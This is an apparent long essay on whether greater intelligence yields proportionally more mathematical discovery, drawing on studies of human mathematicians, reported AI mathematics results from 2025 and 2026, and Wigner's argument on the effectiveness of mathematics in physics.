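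In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found a similar delay among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, whose age at the time of their major work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. They didn't make up for the later start by producing more after early middle age. If a career ends at 65, starting at 31 instead of 25 shortens it by 15%.

We can learn little about mathematicians from the evidence on age, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The ages of Fields medallists are no substitute, because that medal is only for people under 40 or so. The data on teams do include mathematics. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi reported in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007) that the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% between the mid-1950s and 2000, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84.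 This fits Jones's theory, but cheap travel and email would also have encouraged mathematicians to work together.

The burden of knowledge lowers everyone's output, but it can increase a fast learner's advantage. Suppose two people each have 40 years for study and research, and one learns twice as fast as the other.

| Years of study at normal speed | Research years, normal learner | Research years, fast learner | Ratio |
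|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |

As the amount mathematicians must learn before they can do research grows, fast and slow learners both have less time for research, but fast learners lose less. Every human mathematician has to start from nothing, whereas a computer program that has learned a subject can be copied a thousand times without being trained again. The fact that people need longer training therefore doesn't imply that machines will too.

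### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, the economist Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of some quantity divided by the number of researchers working to increase it. They found declines in every area they examined. For decades, for example, the number of components that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years. By the time of their study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 94%.

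"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" covers industries, products and firms, where growth rates are a natural measure, but not mathematics, where they could mislead. Suppose a fixed number of mathematicians prove 1,000 good theorems every year. When the total is 10,000, it grows by 10% a year, and when it reaches 100,000, it grows by 1%. Research productivity, measured as growth per mathematician, has fallen tenfold, although each mathematician proves as many good theorems as before.

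The choice of scale matters for chips too, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. After twenty doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many components to a chip as the first did. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that is almost 60,000 times as many added components per researcher. But the millionth component is worth less to a chip designer than the first, and nobody knows how the value of theorems changes as they accumulate.

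*Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that progress need not stop even though ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues themselves attribute steady growth in computing to research effort rising fast enough to offset falling productivity. If mathematics works the same way, its future depends on how quickly the supply of researchers or computation can grow. The same data can't show how much an abler researcher would achieve, because they measure the number of researchers and the money spent on research, not researchers' ability.

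### Beyond the human range

Some of the rewards in these careers depend on rank. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years. If every mathematician became twice as able, there would be many more theorems but no more medals, and a similar limit applies to posts at the top 50 universities. The link between ability and medals is therefore better evidence of who wins the competition than of how much mathematics the winners add. If a medallist had chosen another career, somebody else might have proved the same theorem a few years later. Agarwal and Gaulé argue that other mathematicians can't easily replace the lost work of the most talented. This is plausible given how much more the gold medallists produce, but the data can't show what would have happened without those medallists.

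Publications and citations are better measures of output, but the results for them can't safely be extended to minds far more capable than ours. For example, each additional Olympiad point is associated with 2.6% more publications, which compounds to about 2.9 times the output between 0 points and 42. A straight line between the same endpoints would differ from this exponential curve by only about 15% at the halfway point, which would be hard to detect because careers vary so much for other reasons. If the scale somehow continued to 420 points, the curve would multiply output by about 48,000 and the straight line by about 20. A third curve could fit the human scores equally well and then level off completely.

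People who take part in the Olympiad also have brains of roughly the same size, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and have a few decades in which to work. If one of these limits is the main thing holding back the best mathematicians, a machine without it could gain far more than the human trend suggests, but it could gain far less if the main obstacle is a shortage of good problems. We can't tell from human careers which is the case, because no mathematician has had ten times the working memory of another, or a thousand years to work.

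## What AI results of 2025 and 2026 show about returns

Human mathematicians differ too little in ability to show what a very large gain would achieve. AI systems provide some of the missing evidence, because they improved enormously in little more than a year and people tested them on the same kinds of problems along the way.

The best measurements come from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI runs. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The top and bottom rows of the table below come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

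| System | Tier 4 score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 1 to 19 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 to 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 to 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 to 1 |

From row to row, the score rises by 8, 25 and 60 percentage points, and the odds multiply by about 3, 4 and 66. The gains grow on both scales, but they don't measure returns because the rows aren't equal steps in ability or spending. Epoch AI also revised the problem set before the last test.

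OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores. This access probably didn't help GPT-5.4 Pro much, since it solved 55% of the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld and only 25% of the other 28.

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September. A system that scores 97.6% misses about one problem in forty. One more miss would halve its ratio of right to wrong answers, and a perfect score would make that ratio infinite, so the test can no longer measure further gains. The problems also have a ceiling, because somebody had to know each answer to write the question.

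The International Mathematical Olympiad had already stopped being a useful test in much the same way. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took three days to solve three of them. A year later, according to SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the time limit.

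### Open problems from May to November 2026

Open problems have no answer key, so they don't have this ceiling. The first famous one that AI settled was the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős thought that the largest possible count grows more slowly than n^1.01, n^1.001 or any other fixed power of n above 1.

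In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements whose counts grow faster than that. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people substantially improved on its result within weeks.

In July, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made from polynomials has an inverse that is also made from polynomials. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has the inverse that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, then its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. A counterexample may be very hard to find, but it can be easy to check by calculating the determinant and exhibiting two inputs that the map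 sends to the same output.

An internal OpenAI model then solved ten more problems, which Aaronson calls significant in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years as a graduate student on one of them, a question about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he hadn't known about the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof, but felt the importance of the new batch "in my bones".

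The next result settled a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, with a complete proof in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). An earlier article in the same newsletter reported that OpenAI had spent millions to solve the problem.

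On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written, and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results took a single prompt to a single AI agent. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computation as three hours of using ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

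The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose we want to colour a map, and each pair of neighbouring countries has a rule that lets us work out either country's colour from the other's. We can easily check whether all the rules can be satisfied by trying each colour for one country and following the rules from there. But if the rules conflict, it may be hard to tell the largest share of them we can satisfy at once. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours, this is at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when we know that the share is either at least 99% or at most 1%.

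This matters because it has implications for other problems. For example, suppose we want to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers, and its important zeros all lie in a strip of the plane. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of that strip. AI approached the hypothesis in three stages, which makes it an unusually informative case for studying returns to intelligence.

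In August an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. None of the 650 ideas in its first round worked, but it found a new result about what share of the zeros lie on the line, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the original request. By mid-October, AI had proved that every zero lies within 3/8 of the line. The full proof followed in November.

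We can compare the last two stages by how tightly they limit the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to n. If every zero lies within a distance d of the line, that error is at most about n^(1/2 + d). For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, the October result limits the error to roughly 10²¹, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹². The last stage was an enormous gain by that measure. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the October result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have, so measured by consequences, the last stage added less than the one before it.

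The timeline in Alpöge's letter announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter's account of what Alpöge and Claude each did. Alpöge had the two of them combine two very different ideas from a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting in the real problem. From there "Claude far outpaced me", Alpöge writes. An older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis depends on something like differentiation, which doesn't work on whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of constructions in place of differentiation, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

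The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. A week earlier, a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) had pointed to another Lean project, which used 240 million lines and more than 240,000 hours of processor time to check the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. The general proof covers infinitely many zeros in about a fourteenth as many lines, so in this case ideas were far more useful than calculation.

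### Where the gains were small

Other results from the same months brought only small numerical improvements. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could achieve a smaller exponent. They assumed the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places, for which standard methods take about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

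The table compares these improvements with OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication, a basic operation on n-by-n grids of numbers. The last column leaves out constant factors, which could easily cancel the smaller savings.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Work saved when n is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% |
| All shortest routes | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% |
| Matrix multiplication | 2.373 | 2.25 | 82% |

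The speedup for 3SUM would halve the work only once the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, so it is useless in practice. The discovery still matters a great deal because many papers had relied on the old assumption to argue that other problems are hard too.

An algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect a network, is a similar case. The best earlier method without randomness was slower than the ideal by a factor of at most 4 on any network people could build, but removing that factor was a major open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three computer scientists removed it in November with an algorithm whose main ideas came entirely from AI.

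A tiny improvement can lead to a large one. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release reduced the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Seven weeks later, OpenAI reduced it to about 1/2. Ignoring constants, the first improvement saves less than a trillionth of the work for a signal with a billion points, and the second saves about four fifths.

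OpenAI also proved that no such method can do better than a power of 1/2, and that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that these lower limits shocked him more than the faster methods did. He had expected that proving a lower limit above 2 for matrix multiplication would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

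The history of matrix multiplication shows that progress can slow because a method is nearly exhausted, even when the problem still has room for large improvements. Between 1990 and the October release, people lowered the exponent by less than 0.01. Someone who plotted those results would have seen returns falling almost to zero and might have concluded that the true exponent was close to 2.37. A completely different approach then lowered it much further. The exact exponent is now known, so no amount of ability can lower it again.

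### A record that needs a new idea

Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

People found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006 and one of rank at least 29 in 2024. AI-assisted searchers then raised the record twice in four days. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists *curve #273*, of rank at least 30, from 20 August 2026 and *curve #302*, of rank at least 31, from 23 August. A curve of rank at least 32 followed in October, but searchers had found none of higher rank by late November.

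"Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits", an article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* series, explains why progress slowed. All the new curves come from slicing a special surface, a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who found several more such surfaces, estimates that people have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found thousands with rank at least 30 or 31, but only three with rank at least 32.

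Returns behave this way when successes at each higher level become rarer faster than the search grows. Searching ten times as much might produce thirty curves of rank 32 and still none of rank 33. Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the three curves, told Quanta Magazine that settling whether ranks have a limit seems to require "some kind of genuine new idea". Lewis Combes, another of the finders, had half-expected a secret general method to produce new records every week, but he sees no sign that anyone has such a method.

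It may be too soon to call this a limit of AI. Thousands of people and programs have pushed one method very hard, as mathematicians did with matrix multiplication before October. We don't know whether a better method exists. If ranks have a limit, no method can raise the record forever.

Four Millennium Prize problems also remained at least partly open in late November, according to Yam News: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. AI settled two of the six problems that were open at the start of the year, so the four that remain are weak evidence that returns are falling.

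### More ability, more attempts or cheaper checking

A burst of headlines about AI proofs could result from more capable systems, more attempts by companies, or easier ways to check which attempts worked.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the success rate was about 9%. A much more capable model would have produced the same number of groups by solving 93% of 400 problems. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of use, counting the failures, rather than three.

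Running the same model again has solved fewer additional problems than one might expect. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, with slightly different set-ups. It solved six of the 48 problems each time and eight in total, including four both times. If it had had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem in each run, it would on average have solved about 11 in total and fewer than one both times. Most problems were evidently much harder for the model than the others, and more attempts would mainly have repeated its earlier successes. Two runs are a small sample, but repetition alone is very unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 97.6%.

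To measure returns to compute, we would need success rates on one fixed list of problems at several budgets, and the October release gives results for only one. The Navier–Stokes solution cost vastly more than three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but OpenAI may have spent so much because the problem was famous, so we can't tell from these two figures how quickly cost rises with difficulty.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude failed to prove in August and proved with Alpöge in November. But the second effort drew on Alpöge's guidance and on new ideas that hadn't existed in August, so by the definitions used for returns to ability, the data had changed as well as the reasoner. The comparison does show how quickly one AI discovery can make another possible, since less than six weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement and the end of the proof.

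Selection is a further problem, because companies announce the problems their models solve. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that before November one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still projected a solution around 2035. The result is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how much discovery each step in ability added.

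Rival companies often reached the same result at nearly the same time. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. The conjecture is that calculating the permanent of a large square grid of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than calculating the determinant of a grid of the same size, even though the two have similar formulas. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Anthropic's proof gives a slightly higher minimum for the permanent than OpenAI's. Mathematics would have lost very little if only one company had produced a proof, so a small lead in ability is worth less than the race between them suggests.

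Formally checking proofs has also become much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb that putting a page of an undergraduate textbook into a proof assistant takes a person 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken a person 132,800 hours, and OpenAI did it in 17. This comparison may overstate the speedup, since many agents may have been working during those 17 hours and the factor of 20 is a guess, but the speedup is still very large. Mathematicians had expected to spend several years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the proof assistant Lean, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic did it in 11 days.

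Easy checking makes extra attempts more valuable and successes more reliable. When the Riemann proof appeared, Aaronson noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

A checker with a bug could still accept a false proof, and AI systems became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it along with several independent checkers, and separately confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the real Riemann hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They finished within about a day. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

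### What mathematicians make of the proofs

Opinions about what AI could do in mathematics went out of date quickly in 2026. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found no single world-beating breakthrough, though the mathematician Terence Tao called 2025 the year when AI started being useful for many tasks. The unit distance result came five weeks later. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that no earlier AI proof "has come close" to its standard, and the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously so far. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes both.

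In June, the best model solved six of ten research problems in a test called First Proof, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) concluded that AI fell short of top mathematicians. In August, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, in Scientific American, judged that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Both articles described the systems and results of the time fairly, but they did not predict the following months well.

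The most lasting criticism is that the proofs are hard to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. In messages Aaronson published, Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and of steps that used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition in future releases. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to greatly simplify the Riemann proof, and Aaronson thinks people will need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

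Mathematicians often distinguish between solving problems and building theories, which means introducing concepts that organise a whole area. The Unique Games proof suggests that AI may be able to contribute to theories as well as solve problems. Moshkovitz says that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones that specialists had been using. A theory could perhaps be built from this code, but Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists, in which case the code may turn out to be unnecessary. As Gangloff found for definitions in Lean's library, later use is the best guide to whether a concept was worth having, and nobody has had time to use this one much.

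The new concepts that people have described in AI results so far also served existing questions, whereas Langlands's letter gave mathematicians questions they hadn't known they wanted to answer. The 2026 results offer little evidence either way on whether AI systems can do the same, because companies mostly gave them known problems to solve.

### Working through a backlog

Mathematicians have built up a stock of unsolved problems over more than a century. As an AI system improves through the range of difficulty where most of these problems lie, it will solve many of them in a short time and then fewer, even if mathematics is endless.

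Suppose a company tries 4,000 problems whose difficulties follow a bell curve, and its model improves in equal steps of one standard deviation. Successive steps would solve about 90, 540, 1,370, 1,370, 540 and 90 problems. After three steps, returns would appear to be growing rapidly, but after six, almost no problems would be left. OpenAI's 372 groups out of 4,000 problems would put its October model partway through the second step. Nobody knows whether the difficulties follow a bell curve, and the hardest problems may be much harder than this example allows. But any finite list must eventually stop yielding results, as Tier 4 of FrontierMath did.

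After the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson called P versus NP the "Final Boss of the Math We've Cared About". People listed those problems before any of this happened, and what comes after them depends on how quickly good new questions appear. Some can come from the answers themselves. People asked for fifty years whether the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, and the answer, exactly 9/4, raises the question of why it has that value.

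## Why mathematics works so well in physics

Physicists have often found that someone had already developed the mathematics they needed, for reasons unrelated to physics. If this keeps happening, a reasoner that proved far more theorems than we do might also discover far more about the physical world. Whether to expect that depends on why mathematics has worked so well in physics so far.

The physicist Eugene Wigner made this question famous in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), where he called the usefulness of mathematics in the natural sciences "something bordering on the mysterious".

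### Wigner's argument

Whole numbers and triangles come from experience, but Wigner thought mathematicians had devised most of the advanced concepts for the clever arguments and beautiful theorems they allow. He wrote that mathematicians would soon run out of interesting theorems if they used only the concepts in their axioms, so they have to keep inventing new ones.

Complex numbers, which include a square root of −1, are a striking example. Algebraists in the sixteenth century used them to solve cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, their formula gives the sum of a cube root of 2 + 11√−1 and a cube root of 2 − 11√−1. These roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, so the √−1 terms cancel and the solution is 4. Nothing people could observe suggested such numbers. Yet Wigner considered them almost necessary in the laws of quantum mechanics, which physicists found almost four centuries later.

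He then gave three cases in which mathematical laws proved far more accurate than anyone had reason to expect.

Newton tested his law of gravitation by comparing a falling stone with the moon. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. Dividing the stone's acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second by 3,600 gives about 0.0027, which matches the moon's acceleration in its orbit. According to Wigner, Newton could verify his law only to about 4%, but it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent, which is at least 40,000 times better.

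Quantum mechanics began with rules of calculation that Werner Heisenberg worked out for atoms. Max Born noticed that they were the rules for multiplying matrices, grids of numbers that mathematicians had studied for decades. Born, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan then put matrices in place of position and momentum in the old equations of motion. The new theory worked for hydrogen, which Wigner found understandable because Heisenberg's rules came partly from older work on hydrogen. He was surprised that it also worked for helium. Heisenberg's rules are meaningless for helium, because they assume regularly repeating motion and its two electrons don't move that way. Yet by the time Wigner wrote, the theory's value for helium's lowest energy level agreed with experiment to one part in ten million, the limit of measurement at the time. Wigner concluded that physicists had "got something out" of the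 equations that they hadn't put in.

The Lamb shift is a tiny difference between two energy levels of hydrogen that earlier theory predicted would be equal. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, explains the difference. Wigner called this explanation a purely mathematical theory and said that experiment's only direct contribution was to show that there was an effect to measure. Calculation and measurement agreed to better than one part in a thousand.

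Later measurements have mostly strengthened Wigner's case. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the light that takes hydrogen from one energy level to another has a frequency of 730,690,248,610.79 kilohertz. The theoretical value is the same to the last digit, though both numbers are uncertain by a fraction of a kilohertz. The comparison tests the quantum corrections behind the Lamb shift to 0.5 parts per million, about 2,000 times as precisely as in Wigner's day. But the theoretical value depends on measurements of the proton's size and of a constant that sets the scale of hydrogen's energies, so it doesn't come from mathematics alone.

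Theory and measurement no longer agree as well for helium. They match to better than one part in ten billion for some frequencies, according to *Metrology in a two-electron atom* (2025). But the measured energy needed to remove an electron from one long-lived state differs from theory by nine times the estimated uncertainty. *Theory for the Rydberg states of helium* (2025) gives the gap as 0.48 megahertz, or about four parts in ten billion. A new particle is an unlikely cause, according to *Testing Exotic Electron-Electron Interactions with the Helium Ionization-Energy Anomaly* (2026), and the discrepancy may come from small terms that physicists have not yet calculated properly.

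Wigner found it unreasonable that concepts people had chosen for their beauty and ease of manipulation appear in the laws of physics, and that laws built from them on crude evidence are so accurate. He compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens door after door on the first or second try. He thought it obvious that physicists need mathematics to calculate with laws already in mathematical form, and he treated the existence of laws and our ability to discover them as separate miracles.

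### A geometry sixty years early

The history of general relativity fits Wigner's description well. On a flat map, the distance ds between two nearby points depends on how far apart they are east to west (dx) and north to south (dy):

ds² = dx² + dy²

This formula fails for longitude and latitude on a globe, because a degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60° north. A formula for the globe needs coefficients that change from place to place. In an 1854 lecture, Bernhard Riemann described geometries in which the coefficients can vary almost freely, in any number of dimensions.

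Albert Einstein later wanted to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, which requires a formula of this kind in four dimensions, with ten coefficients. His friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to non-Euclidean geometry, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics*. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and it explained why Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's law predicts.

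However, Riemann developed his geometry with some thought of physics, and he ended the lecture by asking what forces might give real space its geometry. Complex numbers are a clearer example of mathematics that came before its use in physics.

Mercury's orbit also shows that Newton's law is extremely accurate but not quite right, so great accuracy doesn't prove that a law is final. This combination of accuracy and error worried Wigner. He gave the example of the free-electron theory, which describes many properties of metals very well although physicists regard it as a crude approximation.

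### Seeing what we look for

The mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) tried to explain what Wigner had left unexplained. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, he suggested that physicists find mathematical laws partly because they approach nature with mathematical ideas. He used the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of people who fish with a net and conclude from their catch that fish in the sea have a minimum size.

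Hamming thought that Galileo found his law of falling bodies by reasoning rather than experiment. Suppose two identical bricks fall side by side. Tying them together with a thread makes them one object that is twice as heavy, but it shouldn't make them fall faster, so speed can't depend on weight alone. Hamming argued that the inverse-square law can also be found by reasoning. If the sun's influence spreads evenly through three-dimensional space, then at twice the distance it covers a sphere with four times the area and is a quarter as strong.

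Both arguments still need experiments, though. The argument about bricks doesn't rule out a world in which lead falls faster than wood. And not every force in three-dimensional space follows an inverse-square law, since the force between protons and neutrons fades much faster with distance.

Hamming also pointed out that people change the mathematics when it doesn't fit. Single numbers couldn't describe forces, which have directions, so people invented vectors. This explains why physicists usually have suitable mathematics for what they have already observed, but not why the same mathematics works for observations it wasn't fitted to. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten measurements, but will usually miss an eleventh. If the true strength of gravity could have been anywhere within 4% of Newton's value, there was only about a 1 in 40,000 chance that it would be within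 a ten-thousandth of a per cent of that value. *The role of mathematics in contemporary theoretical physics* contains a similar objection, that there is no obvious reason why an economical summary of present knowledge should predict future observations so well.

Evolution doesn't explain much of mathematics' success in physics either. Natural selection may have favoured minds that model the world accurately, but Hamming counted at most 200 generations since science began, which is probably too few for selection to have had much effect. Our ancestors also didn't need to understand atoms to survive. Hamming concluded that all his explanations together were not enough.

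If these explanations were enough, more mathematics would give physicists more tools for describing what they can already observe, but we would have little reason to expect it to reveal laws that hold far beyond the data.

### Mathematics that came from physics

A simpler explanation is that people developed much of mathematics in order to do physics. Visser (2017) takes this view in *The utterly prosaic connection between physics and mathematics*, and adds that physics has usually advanced most where people managed to develop useful mathematics for it, as with Newton's calculus. Leifer (2015) goes further in *Mathematics Is Physics*, arguing that mathematical theories are about the physical world, though he admits that this looks absurd at first because mathematical truth seems to have nothing to do with physical things. Franklin (2025) defends a related view in *Is the "unreasonable effectiveness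 of mathematics" a miracle that points to God?*, arguing that mathematics studies properties that physical things really have, such as symmetry and ratio.

This explanation works well for calculus and fairly well for Riemann's geometry. It is less convincing for complex numbers, or for groups, which Évariste Galois introduced to study the symmetries of polynomial equations and which later became central to particle physics. Even if abstract concepts keep some connection with experience because people first saw symmetry in ordinary objects, it's hard to see why experience with stones and surfaces should lead to concepts that describe the inside of a helium atom.

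If mathematics is useful because of its contact with physics, it should become less useful as it develops further from observation. A reasoner that proved theorems in isolation would produce mostly unused theory, along with better tools for the kinds of physics that had inspired its concepts. It would find new physical laws mainly when experiments gave it new problems.

### Where the simple parts are

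Perhaps mathematics seems to fit nature because physicists study the parts that it fits. Wigner stressed that the laws of nature cover only a small part of what we know. Newton's laws give the acceleration of every planet, but not how many planets there are or where they started. Physicists call such facts initial conditions and don't expect simple laws for them. People once thought it was a law that planets move in circles, but physicists now treat the shape of an orbit as a result of the planet's initial conditions.

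Some physicists find the success of mathematics less mysterious once they consider its limits. Smolin (2015) argues in *A naturalist account of the limited, and hence reasonable, effectiveness of mathematics* that no mathematical object matches the universe as a whole.

Even simple laws can have consequences that are hard to work out. Newton could describe how two bodies orbit each other, but no simple formula does the same for three. Karl Sundman published an exact solution in 1912 as an infinite sum, but the number of terms needed to match astronomers' observations has about eight million digits. Still, the law of gravitation works as well for three bodies as for two, and astronomers use computers to predict eclipses centuries ahead, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems too harsh when it counts the three-body problem as a failure of mathematics.

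Mathematics has a much worse record outside physics. The same article quotes the mathematician Israel Gelfand's quip about the "unreasonable ineffectiveness" of mathematics in biology and cites K. Vela Velupillai for a similar complaint about economics.

Biology has some mathematical laws, including one that G. H. Hardy published in 1908. Suppose a gene comes in two types, a fraction q of all copies are of the rarer type, and people choose partners without regard to it. Then q² of people have two copies of the rarer type, and 2q(1 − q) have one. If 1% of people have two copies, q is 0.1 and 18% have one. But the rule fails if the gene affects survival or if newcomers bring different genes, as often happens. Electrons are all alike, whereas organisms differ in many ways that may matter. In economics, people also react to theories about them. If someone published a reliable rule for predicting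 share prices, traders would use it until it stopped working.

People may still be able to make good predictions without short laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that uses no explicit formulas but predicts protein shapes more accurately than decades of human effort had managed.

Selection explains why physics looks more mathematical than the world in general, but not why the simple parts include the most fundamental ones. *Computational Platonism* (2025) reduces Wigner's puzzle to the question of why the rules of our universe are short. Nobody knows why they should be, but if they are, their accuracy is less surprising. For example, Newton's check against the moon, accurate to 4%, restricts the exponent in his law of gravity only to between about 1.99 and 2.01, but that is enough to identify it as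 2 if it has to be a whole number.

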